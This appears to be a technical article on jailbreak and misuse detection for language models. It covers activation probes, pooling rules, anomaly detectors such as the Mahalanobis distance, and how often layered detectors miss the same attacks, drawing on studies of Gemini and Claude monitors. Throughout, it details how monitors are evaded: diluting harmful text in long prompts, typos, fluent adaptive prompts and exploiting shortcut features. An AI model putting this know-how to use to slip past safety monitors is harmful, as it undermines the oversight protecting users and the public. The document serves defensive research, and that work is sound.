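The mean misses any short harmful passage in a longer text. Attention can handle moderate dilution, but a weight of 148 is too small to offset a million ordinary tokens. The maximum and this moving average never miss a short passage, but a single stray token is enough to trigger them. The window ignores the stray token, but it would also miss evidence scattered in single words across a prompt.

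Rules that keep the highest score also raise more false alarms on longer texts. If each token in a harmless text had an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt would trigger a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt about 59% of the time. The real increase is smaller because neighbouring tokens have related scores.

The best rule for combining information across tokens depends on which tokens carry the evidence. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations that could lead to significant harm, including medical and financial ones that involve no misuse. Attention, the mean and an average weighted by the probe's own scores worked best, while using only the last token did consistently badly. They suggest this is because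 the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its tokens. Taking the maximum score came close to the best rules on one medical dataset, perhaps because specific words there were enough to identify the stakes.

McKenzie and colleagues chose an attention probe because it performed best on development data, but a single word could still cause a false alarm. The probe rated a question about carrying a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not when the word "emergency" was removed. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model tested as a classifier. They therefore recommend using probes as a first filter whose alarms trigger further analysis.

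### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how probes perform on text unlike their training data. They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in user prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is difficult because defenders of computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers.

The training set was small, with 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. The probes took activations from a layer halfway through the model, and most passed them through a small neural network before scoring them. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data, which they also used to set the threshold.

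Kramár and colleagues deliberately made the test sets different from the training data. The short harmless prompts were all about coding and came from a different Google product than the ones used in training. Another test set contained known jailbreaks, which were absent from the training set. The biggest difference was in length. The attacks used in training had fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the long harmless test prompts averaged more than 900,000, mostly computer code. To make long attacks, the researchers put a harmful request before, after or among similar amounts of code.

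| Detector | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 5.2% |
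| Attention in rolling windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% |

The results match the pattern in the invented prompts. The mean-pooled probe caught 86% of short attacks and less than 1% of long ones. Attention pooling was among the best on short text but missed 88% of long attacks. The moving average caught nearly all the long attacks, but it also flagged 14% of the long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

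Kramár and colleagues tried two new designs. MultiMax has several heads, each with its own weights v_h. Each head keeps only its highest-scoring token, and the probe adds up the results:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h}\max_{j}\; v_h \cdot y_j$$

Here y_j is the token's activation vector after it passes through the small neural network. Ordinary tokens can't dilute a maximum, so this probe missed almost no long attacks. However, it flagged 8% of the long harmless prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82% of them.

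The other design computes an attention-weighted average within each 10-token window and keeps the highest. The window limits how many tokens can dilute a harmful passage, and averaging reduces the effect of isolated spikes. This probe missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, although it was trained only on short text. Kramár and colleagues chose it for their further experiments.

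Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about equally well, but it took 22 times the computing resources of training on short ones, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the training chips' memory. Google also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 probe designs and arrived at maximum-based pooling on its own. Its best design and the rolling-window probe were statistically indistinguishable in performance.

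The best rule for Gemini isn't necessarily the best elsewhere. On a group of public classification datasets whose training and test examples came from the same source, ordinary attention pooling performed best or close to it. The rolling windows help when the deployed system receives much longer text than the probe was trained on.

Google has since deployed misuse probes in Gemini, and this study informed their design. In the study, the selected probe missed 9% of short, undisguised attack requests and 42% of attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, and they cite research arguing that doing so is extremely hard and may be impossible.

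### Anthropic's probe for whole exchanges

Google's probes score only what the user sends. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues built for Constitutional Classifiers++ also scores the model's answer as the model writes it, so a jailbreak has to keep the score low on both the prompt and the harmful answer.

For each token, this probe joins the activations from every layer into one long vector. The open model that Cunningham and colleagues use for their compute estimate has 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, so the probe needs 188,416 weights. The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, and the deployed system has a similar probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A larger classifier labeled each training exchange with a probability that it was harmful.

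During training the probe averages its scores over the latest 16 tokens:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} s_{t-k}$$

The smoothing prevents one odd token from making an exchange look harmful. In operation, the developers replace the window with a moving average, which requires storing only one number instead of the last 16 scores.

Training also has to account for the fact that the probe makes a prediction at every token, while each label describes a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful afterwards. If training gave every token equal weight, the shared paragraph would count once as harmful and once as harmless, and the probe could do no better there than predict a 50% chance of harm. It would then raise alarms in the middle of harmless conversations.

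Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss at each position by how harmful the probe currently rates it:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_t a_t\,\ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)\big), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}$$

Here y is the label, ℓ is the loss at a single position, and τ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest scores. Cunningham and colleagues set τ to 1. If an exchange has three positions with smoothed scores of −3, −3 and 3, the third carries 99.5% of the weight. When the exchange is harmful, rating the first two positions as harmless adds almost nothing to the loss, and those ratings may well be correct. When the exchange is harmless, almost all of the loss comes from the false alarm at the third position. This weighting suits a streaming system, in which a single alarm cuts off the rest of the answer.

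Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people had tried to get dangerous chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information. None of these people had contributed to the training data. The threshold allowed refusals on 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. With all layers, the attack success rate was about 1.4%. Removing parts of the design made it worse:

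- Probes that used fewer layers consistently let more attacks through.
- Without smoothing or the weighted loss, the attack success rate was at its highest. Adding either one helped, and the two together worked best.
- Smoothing over about 16 tokens worked best. Much shorter and much longer windows both did worse.
- Two alternative losses, based on the highest probability so far in the exchange, also did worse.

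The probe beat the smaller of two language models trained as classifiers and almost matched the larger one, Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The 1.4% may make the probe look slightly better than it is, because Cunningham and colleagues compared the windows and losses on the same evaluation data and counted an attack as stopped if the probe raised an alarm at any point, even if some harmful text had already come out.

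A larger problem is that the recorded exchanges were written before the probe scored them, so nobody could notice a refusal, change the prompt and try again. If 1.4% of 7,000 exchanges succeed, roughly 100 get past the probe. A real attacker who found one of them would reuse and vary it instead of returning to prompts that fail. The attacker's success rate would then depend on how quickly somebody can find a weakness and how widely it works. A probe that misses 1.4% of recorded attacks could therefore be defeated months sooner than one that misses 5%.

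A test set also becomes less informative with repeated use, because developers who keep adjusting a detector until it handles the same attacks may fit it to those attacks in particular. Cunningham and colleagues warn about this and conclude that regular human attempts to break the system remain essential. Their own large round of such attempts tested the probe together with the second classifier, so we can't tell from it how long the probe would have lasted alone.

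### Accurate for the wrong reason

Training optimizes a probe to separate the examples it is given, so the probe can rely on any feature that separates them, even if that feature is unrelated to harm.

Suppose a probe scores prompts by a weighted sum of two numbers in the activations, one that tracks harm and one that tracks a style of phrasing. Every harmful training prompt has 1 for harm and 3 for phrasing, and every harmless one has 0 for both. Many pairs of weights would separate the two groups, but fitting methods usually penalise large weights. Among the pairs that give harmful prompts a score of 1, the one with the smallest sum of squares is 0.1 for harm and 0.3 for phrasing. With these weights and a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies every training prompt correctly. But a new harmful prompt without the phrasing scores only 0.1 and passes, while a harmless one with the phrasing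 scores 0.9 and triggers an alarm.

Real probes behave much like this when their training data is narrow. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless collection of prompts. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two collections but fell sharply on harmful requests from other collections. One probe on Gemma-3-27B had 99.4% accuracy on its original collections but caught only 1.2% of the requests in AdvBench and none in HarmBench, another standard set. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original collections, so the probes' high accuracy there was not good evidence that they had found anything deeper.

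Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of the requests and kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B flagged 79% of the harmless prompts they made this way from AdvBench. After they had the same prompts paraphrased, it flagged 4%. The probe had evidently learned the phrasing of AdvBench requests.

More varied training data helps, though it doesn't remove the problem. *When Benchmarks Lie* pools 18 datasets and tests each probe on a dataset left out of its training. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 in ordinary testing to 0.912, and the drop across four models ranged from 8 to 16.5 points. A classifier on the same activations could identify a prompt's dataset 89% of the time. Several datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so recognising one of them is enough to predict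 the label.

The evidence doesn't show that such shortcuts cause the whole drop. Removing 14 features that the study had identified as shortcuts barely changed the AUROC, because other features compensated for them. Removing the directions that best identified the datasets made the probes slightly worse on unfamiliar data. Some of the information that identifies a dataset seems to also identify attacks. None of seven standard remedies closed the gap.

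Probes can also use a request's topic as a proxy for harm. Schwarz tested probes on pairs of similarly phrased requests about the same subject, one harmful and one legitimate. The probes on five models had AUROCs of at least 0.996 on ordinary test data, but only 0.70 to 0.86 on the main set of 70 pairs. At their original thresholds, they still caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in the pairs, but they also flagged between 69% and 99% of the harmless ones. These probes had mostly learned to recognise dangerous subjects. They would still stop plain harmful requests, but they would also turn away many of the security researchers and content moderators who work on the same subjects.

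The activations did contain the finer distinction. When Schwarz trained new probes on matched pairs, the probes could separate harmful requests from harmless ones on all three models tested. The original training data did not require that distinction, because topic alone was enough to tell its harmful requests from its harmless ones.

Developers can improve a probe by changing its training data. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved its performance significantly.

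Adding an instruction can also change what the probe reads. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) had the model process a short instruction to classify the user's message, recorded the activations at the end of that instruction, and then discarded the instruction so that it didn't affect the model's answer to the user. This raised the AUROC by up to about 4 points on datasets absent from training, and it helped in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. Asking for the meaningless labels A and B helped about as much as asking for "malicious" or "benign", so David and Fomin don't claim that their probe reads true harmfulness.

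Changes that preserve a prompt's meaning can still change a probe's score. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), adding many common typos to prompts cut a single-token probe's detection rate by 12 points at a 1% false positive rate, and adjusting the threshold could not fully recover the loss. The activations shift most at the misspelled word, and the effect fades over the following tokens. Misspellings also raise perplexity, so a perplexity filter might help a probe here, although many harmless prompts contain typos too.

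Better training makes a probe's score track harm more closely, but the training loss covers only the harmful examples developers have collected, so it can't penalise a probe for missing other kinds of attack. Nothing in the model forces a harmful answer to produce a high score, either. A linear probe on a vector of 4,096 numbers measures one direction. The activations can change along the 4,095 directions orthogonal to it without affecting the score, and the model's next words may depend on any of them.

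The probe and the model's own refusals may also fail together. If a jailbreak works because the model's activations represent the request as harmless, a probe that reads that representation accurately won't flag the request. This could partly explain why the probe that Alotaibi and Ahmed trained on Vicuna-7B blocked most plain harmful requests but no fluent jailbreaks. Their result is equally consistent with the probe having learned the phrasing of plain requests.

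## How anomaly detectors judge whether activations look normal

A probe can miss an attack that is unlike anything in its training data. Developers can fit an activation anomaly detector to the activations of prompts they trust, so it doesn't need examples of attacks. (A perplexity filter is in effect an anomaly detector for text.) In principle, an activation anomaly detector can catch a kind of jailbreak that nobody has seen before. However, it measures only how unusual the activations are, so it can flag harmless prompts that are unusual and miss harmful ones that aren't.

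### The Mahalanobis distance

The standard measure of how far a vector lies from normal is the Mahalanobis distance, which the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936. For an activation vector x, it is

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (x-\mu)}$$

Here μ is the average of the trusted activations, so x − μ is the deviation of the prompt's activations from that average. Σ is the covariance matrix of the trusted activations. Its diagonal holds the variance of each number in the vector, and its other entries record how pairs of numbers vary together. Multiplying by the inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives less weight to deviations in directions where trusted activations vary widely and more weight where they hardly vary. The ⊤ turns the deviation on the left from a column into a row, so the product is a single number.

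Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, which vary independently with variances of 4 and 0.25. For a deviation of a along the first axis and b along the second, the distance is

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{a^2}{4} + \frac{b^2}{0.25}}$$

The distance is the number of standard deviations between the prompt and the average. The standard deviation is 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second, so a deviation of 2 gives a distance of 1 along the first axis and 4 along the second.

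The off-diagonal entries matter when numbers vary together. Suppose two numbers each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. A prompt that is 1 above average on both has a distance of about 1.03. A prompt that is 1 above average on one and 1 below on the other has a distance of about 4.5, because trusted prompts rarely show that combination.

### A probe and an anomaly detector in the same plane

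In the earlier example of a plane with variances of 4 and 0.25, suppose the average is at the origin and the anomaly detector flags any point at a distance above 3. The boundary is then an ellipse that extends 6 units from the origin along the first axis and 1.5 along the second. If the trusted activations follow a normal distribution, about 1.1% of them fall outside it.

A probe that flags any point whose first number is above 3 has a straight boundary that cuts through the ellipse.

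| Point | Probe's score (threshold 0) | Distance (threshold 3) | Probe | Anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 1 | 2 | Flags | Passes |
| (0, 2) | −3 | 4 | Passes | Flags |
| (4, 2) | 1 | 4.5 | Flags | Flags |
| (1, 0.5) | −2 | 1.1 | Passes | Passes |

The point (4, 0) could be a harmful request in everyday wording. The probe flags it, but trusted prompts vary so much along the first axis that the anomaly detector scores it as normal. The point (0, 2) could be a new attack that the probe's training data didn't cover, or a harmless prompt in an odd format. A jailbreak at (1, 0.5) would get past both detectors.

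### From two directions to thousands

A deviation in one direction is much harder to notice when there are thousands of numbers instead of two. If the trusted activations follow a normal distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared standard normal values. *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this to set thresholds. With 4,096 numbers, the squared distance averages 4,096, and 99% of normal prompts stay below about 4,310.

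An attack that shifts the activations by 4 standard deviations in one direction adds only about 16 to the squared distance, even though only about 1 normal prompt in 16,000 deviates that far in any given direction. An otherwise average prompt would cross the threshold only if the shift were nearly 15 standard deviations. If the activations consisted of 64 numbers, a shift of 5.5 standard deviations would be enough.

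The covariance matrix is also difficult to estimate. With 4,096 or fewer examples, the estimated matrix for 4,096 numbers has no inverse. Developers solve this by measuring fewer directions or by blending the estimate with a simpler matrix, which is called shrinkage. Real activations follow a normal distribution only roughly, so developers often set the threshold using the scores of trusted prompts instead of the formula.

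### Other descriptions of normal activations

If the trusted prompts include both computer code and conversation, a single average may lie in the empty space between the two groups. A class-conditional distance gives each group its own average and measures how far a prompt is from the nearest one. *MahaVar* (2026) states that this method assumes each class follows a normal distribution and all classes share one covariance matrix. The variant Mahalanobis++ first rescales every vector to the same length, which is meant to bring the data closer to these assumptions.

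*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses a class-conditional distance to detect jailbreaks. It takes activations from a guard model separate from the chatbot, a version of GPT-2 trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe. The detector flags any prompt whose activations are far from both the average for safe prompts and the average for unsafe ones. A plain harmful request counts as normal because it is close to the unsafe average, so the guard model has to block it by labeling it unsafe.

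The detector caught 95.5% of 1,050 test jailbreaks, which covered ten known kinds, with its threshold at the 99th percentile of the training prompts. Its precision was 96.8%, which implies about 33 false alarms among the 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. These results may overstate the method's performance. Every ordinary training prompt had fewer than 100 characters, while many jailbreaks are long, so the detector may partly measure length. Yang and colleagues also used 17,176 jailbreak prompts to train the guard model to separate ordinary prompts from unusual ones, so the detector did not rely on trusted data alone.

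Other methods drop the assumption that normal activations form ellipses around an average, or measure only some directions:

- **Principal components** are the directions in which trusted activations vary most. Keeping only the top few makes the covariance easier to estimate, but it assumes that attacks show up in those directions. In the plane above, a detector that kept only the first axis would give (0, 2) a distance of zero.
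- **Local outlier factor** compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. If a point is 3 units from its nearest neighbours, and they are 1 unit from theirs, the factor is roughly 3. Normal data can have any shape, but the trusted set has to cover all of it, since a harmless prompt of a missing kind will have no close neighbours.
- **Autoencoder reconstruction error** comes from a neural network trained to compress trusted activations and rebuild them. The method assumes that the network will rebuild normal activations well and abnormal ones badly. If a simple autoencoder had to compress the plane above to one number, it would keep the first axis, rebuild (4, 0) exactly and turn (0, 2) into (0, 0), an error of 2.

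A detector that keeps only the top principal components, the directions in which normal activations vary most, may discard the information it needs. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the most revealing anomalies appear in directions where normal prompts vary little.

### A test with trusted data only

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose compared many of these methods in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025). They trained two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another. The detectors had to identify from the activations when a model was using the faulty rule. The trusted data were easy questions with four names from the first group, and the test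 used hard questions with names that were not in the trusted data.

Among the detectors fitted only to trusted data, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. The local outlier factor did slightly better, at 0.85 and 0.76. The task affected AUROC much more than the choice of detector did. Averaged over detectors, the AUROC on Llama was 0.97 for squaring numbers and 0.53 for judging the sentiment of a text, although the model had clearly learned to behave differently in the sentiment task. No detector worked on every model and task. The Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor tended to succeed and fail in the same cases, with a correlation of 0.97 between their results, so running both would add little.

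An anomaly detector can rely on shortcuts, just as a probe can. In the original version of the task, every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every faulty one contained Bob, so a detector could succeed by reacting to an unfamiliar name. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, detection got much worse on many of the tasks. Their anomalies were faulty answering rules, not jailbreaks, so the AUROCs are better evidence about the general method than about how many jailbreaks it would catch.

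### Following activations through layers and answers

A detector can also examine how activations change from one layer to the next. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* measures these changes at the prompt's last token, assuming they are similar across normal prompts.

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) track which other prompts a new prompt resembles. They keep 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts. At each layer, they sort all 1,600 by how close their activations are to the new prompt's, then record the average rank of the ten nearest benign ones. If the ten closest references are all benign, the average rank is 5.5. If the 20 closest are malicious and the next ten are benign, it is 25.5.

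The ranks at all layers form a path, and an isolation forest scores how unusual that path is. The forest splits data at random and treats points that are separated from the rest after few splits as anomalies. Zhang and colleagues fitted it only to paths from benign prompts. They assume that benign prompts stay close to other benign prompts at every layer, while jailbreaks start near malicious prompts and move towards benign ones in later layers.

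Across four open models and ten kinds of jailbreak, the detector's average AUROC was 0.94. The share of attacks it caught depended heavily on the false positive rate the operator would accept. Against gibberish suffixes, it caught 93% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, 74% at 1% and only 19% at 0.1%.

*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tracks activations while the model writes its answer. It projects activations from eight layers onto 64 principal components, then measures each token's Mahalanobis distance to the averages of 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions. The score is the benign distance minus the malicious one, so it rises as the answer moves towards the malicious average. The method assumes that safe answers stay in a compact benign region. If the smoothed score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, the system pauses and asks a language model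 whether the exchange is safe.

Without a defence, 12 kinds of attack had average success rates of 52% to 75% on four open models. With the full system, the averages fell to between 2% and 10%, and the average on the larger Qwen3-32B was 5%. At the end of the prompt, the jailbreaks' activations often overlapped with those of benign prompts. They moved towards the malicious region only as the model wrote its answer. Alarms typically came 18 to 33 tokens into the answer, but for one kind of attack they took about 86 tokens on average, by which time the model may already have written something harmful.

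### Attacks adapted to the detector

Only one of these four studies tested its detector against attacks adapted to it. The studies also differ in how strictly they kept to trusted data.

| Study | Data behind the detector | Tested against adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Johnston and colleagues | Trusted examples only, in the main setting | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Safe and unsafe prompts, plus jailbreaks | No |
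| Liu and colleagues | Benign and malicious instructions, plus jailbreaks for choosing layers | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Benign and malicious prompts, no jailbreaks | Yes |

In the adaptive test, Zhang and colleagues' detector caught 76% of the attacks on Llama-2-7B and 85% of those on Vicuna-7B. The share of attempts that both produced a harmful answer and escaped detection was 17% on Llama and 13% on Vicuna. Four other detectors, each facing attacks adapted to it, averaged 60% on Llama and 88% on Vicuna. The new detector's use of ranks makes it hard to attack directly, so the simulated attacker had to target approximations of its score, and a better approximation might make the attacks more successful.

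Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, also ran an adaptive test. Their detector reduces each prompt to 15 numbers, which measure how closely the last five tokens' activations at three layers align with a direction linked to refusal. It then computes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearer of two averages, one for harmless prompts and one for harmful prompts. An attacker with full knowledge of this detector succeeded in 7% of attempts on Llama-3-8B. Both adaptive tests used automatically generated suffixes, so we can infer little from them about an attacker who writes fluent prompts.

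### Harmless prompts that look unusual

An anomaly detector can fail by flagging harmless prompts that differ from its trusted data. When Liu and colleagues removed the language model that reviews alarms, the false positive rate on harmless prompts rose by 18.4 points, compared with 1 point for the full system. Even in the full system, the detector triggered an average of 0.47 reviews per harmless prompt on a sensitive-sounding topic, compared with 0.06 per everyday instruction. Zhang and colleagues found that JailDAM, an autoencoder detector for models that process images and text, flagged 27% of harmless but sensitive prompts on one model and 21% on another.

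An operator can reduce these false alarms by adding unusual harmless prompts to the trusted data. Zhang and colleagues did this, and their detector flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words. But a quarter of their trusted prompts came from the same benchmark as those test prompts, so the rate might be higher for similar prompts from other sources. Widening the range of trusted prompts can also make more attacks look normal. If the trusted data include role-play, encoded text and long lists of strange instructions, a jailbreak in one of those formats will no longer stand out.

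### Harmful prompts that look ordinary

A detector can also make the opposite error and pass a harmful prompt because its activations look normal. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) found that jailbreaks make subtle changes to otherwise normal processing rather than disrupting a model's activations as a whole. A distance that adds up deviations in every direction could easily miss such changes. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) found that adding a Mahalanobis detector and a perplexity detector to a guard model raised the share of failures caught by 7 points on average. The Mahalanobis detector helped most on the datasets whose activations were most clearly abnormal, and less where activations looked ordinary.

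Fluent jailbreaks may be especially likely to look ordinary. Trusted prompts and language models' training data both consist mostly of readable text. Gibberish combines tokens in ways that are rare in both, which could push the activations in directions where they normally vary little. The Mahalanobis distance magnifies deviations in those directions. A fluent prompt uses familiar words in familiar combinations, so it may differ from harmless text mainly in meaning. Ordinary prompts also differ widely in meaning, so the detector would give that difference less weight.

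This is a hypothesis, and the block rates only partly support it. At a false positive rate of 5%, Derya and Sunar's detector caught all the encoded prompts in their test and 88% of those with gibberish suffixes. It caught 72% and 58% of the prompts from two automated attacks that write readable text. Derya and Sunar attribute the 58% to natural wording that brings the activations close to those of harmless prompts. But the detector also caught 96% of a set of jailbreaks already in circulation, which are mostly readable too. Each figure comes from only 50 prompts, and the attacks differ in more than fluency.

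Zhang and colleagues' detector identified a fluent attack almost as well as it identified gibberish suffixes, with AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.96 averaged over four models. Derya and Sunar's detector caught the same fluent attack only 58% of the time. If fluent prompts do look more normal, the size of the effect probably depends on which features of the activations a detector measures.

Strange inputs don't always produce strange activations either. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), which used the class-conditional distance on image classifiers, tested images generated to have activations as close as possible to a class average. The images looked like random noise to a person, but the classifier assigned them to the intended class.

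## What happens when one prompt meets both detectors

The share of attacks that get past both a perplexity filter and an activation monitor depends heavily on whether their misses are independent, meaning that an attack that gets past one detector is no more likely than any other attack to get past the other. If each detector missed 10% of attacks and the misses were independent, the pair would miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. Operators can't assume independence just because the detectors measure different things.

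### The joint miss rate

Let a equal 1 when detector A misses an attack and 0 when it blocks the attack, and define b in the same way for detector B. The averages of a and b are the two miss rates, p_A and p_B. The product ab equals 1 only when both detectors miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The covariance of a and b is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which rearranges to

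$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_A\,p_B + \operatorname{cov}(a,b)$$

The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A quantity that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_A\,p_B + \rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}$$

When both miss rates are 10%, the square root is 0.09 and the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

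| Correlation of the misses | Attacks that both miss, per 1,000 | Share of A's misses that B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 37 | 63% |
| 0.6 | 64 | 36% |
| 1 | 100 | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.6, the pair misses 6.4% of attacks, more than six times the rate expected if the detectors were independent. The second detector catches only about a third of the attacks that the first one misses.

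The correlation can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. If A has the lower miss rate, the highest possible correlation is

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_B)}{p_B(1-p_A)}}$$

If one detector misses 10% of jailbreaks and the other misses 90%, the correlation between their misses can be at most 0.11. A low correlation may therefore mean only that one detector misses far more than the other. If a perplexity filter misses every fluent jailbreak, its result never varies and the correlation is undefined. The joint miss rate then equals the activation monitor's miss rate.

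### Why different detectors miss the same attacks

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often two detectors miss the same action, using 560 actions that an AI agent should not be allowed to take, such as destructive commands. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with 1.1% expected from independent judges, a correlation of 0.43 between their misses. Fixed rules that matched text patterns missed 13.4%. The rules and one of the judges both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent detectors.

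That is mildly encouraging for a perplexity filter and an activation monitor, which also work in very different ways. However, Yang could not show that the rules and the judges were independent. On another team's collection of risky code snippets, where every detector missed most cases, the pairs of rules and judges were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence. None of these tests involved an attacker who adapted to the detectors.

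Detectors with nothing in common can still have correlated misses, because some attacks are harder to catch than others. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, explain this for systems that detect intruders on a computer network. Suppose that detector A misses a particular attack x with probability θ_A(x), that B misses it with probability θ_B(x), and that the two make their mistakes independently on that attack. Averaged over all attacks, the joint miss rate is

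$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_A\,p_B + \operatorname{cov}_x\big(\theta_A(x),\,\theta_B(x)\big)$$

The covariance is positive if the attacks that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. Imagine 1,000 attacks, of which 100 are hard and 900 are easy. Each detector misses 80 of the hard ones and 20 of the easy ones, for a miss rate of 10%. If their mistakes are independent within each group, both detectors miss an average of 64 hard attacks (80% of 80%) and fewer than one easy attack. The joint miss rate is therefore 6.4%, and the correlation between their misses is 0.6, even though the detectors share no data, code or method.

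In practice, detectors often have something in common, and *SAGE* (2026) lists shared training data, base models, policies and infrastructure as causes of joint failure. If 2% of attacks defeat every detector for a shared reason, adding more detectors of the same sort cannot bring the joint miss rate below 2%.

The covariance can also be negative, which is better for the operator. Littlewood and Strigini recommend choosing detectors with complementary weaknesses and measuring each one separately on every type of attack, because a single average doesn't show where each detector is weak.

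### When the attacker picks the prompts

The attacker decides which attacks the detectors face. In the example with 1,000 attacks, suppose the attacker learns to send only the hard ones. Each detector now misses 80% of them, and both miss 64%, ten times the earlier joint miss rate. The correlation falls from 0.6 to zero because all the remaining attacks are equally hard, so an operator who monitored only the correlation would think the pair had improved.

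Alotaibi and Ahmed measured block rates for a perplexity filter and a middle-layer probe on Vicuna-7B. At those rates, on an equal mix of plain harmful requests and requests with gibberish suffixes, the filter would miss 50% and the probe 44.5%. If their misses were independent, about 22% of requests would get past both. Only 5.5% would, because the filter blocks every request with a suffix and the probe blocks most plain ones. The correlation between their misses is about −0.67, so the detectors appear to complement each other very well on this mix. Against fluent prompts from an adaptive search, however, each detector on its own missed all 100.

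The search looked for prompts against one detector at a time, so that last result doesn't show whether a single prompt can pass both.

### Seven safeguards on two models

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this directly in the same study, which they released in August 2026 and later revised. They ran Vicuna-7B with seven safeguards and repeated most of the measurements on Llama-2-7b-chat.

| Safeguard | What it does |
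|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Scores the prompt in 16-token windows, using the protected model's own probabilities |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Looks for odd surface features in the text, without using a model |
| Middle-layer probe | Scores activations from a middle layer |
| Early-layer probe | Scores activations from an early layer |
| Guard model | Classifies both the prompt and the answer |
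| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds fixed instructions that make the model readier to refuse |
| Perturbation aggregator | Runs the model on four slightly garbled copies of the prompt and answers with the majority |

None of the seven is an activation anomaly detector. The token-anomaly statistic has a similar name, but it is computed only from text. The study therefore compares perplexity filters with probes and does not show how a detector based on, for example, the Mahalanobis distance would have done on the same prompts. Both probes are linear and score only the prompt, so the results may not apply to a monitor that also scores the answer as the model writes it, as Anthropic's does.

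Alotaibi and Ahmed set the threshold of every detector that has one so that the detector blocked 1% of a separate collection of everyday instructions. They then ran an adaptive search for fluent prompts against each safeguard, using the same 100 harmful requests. They ran each search three times with different random seeds, which gives 300 attempts per safeguard. Each attempt was a single message to the model.

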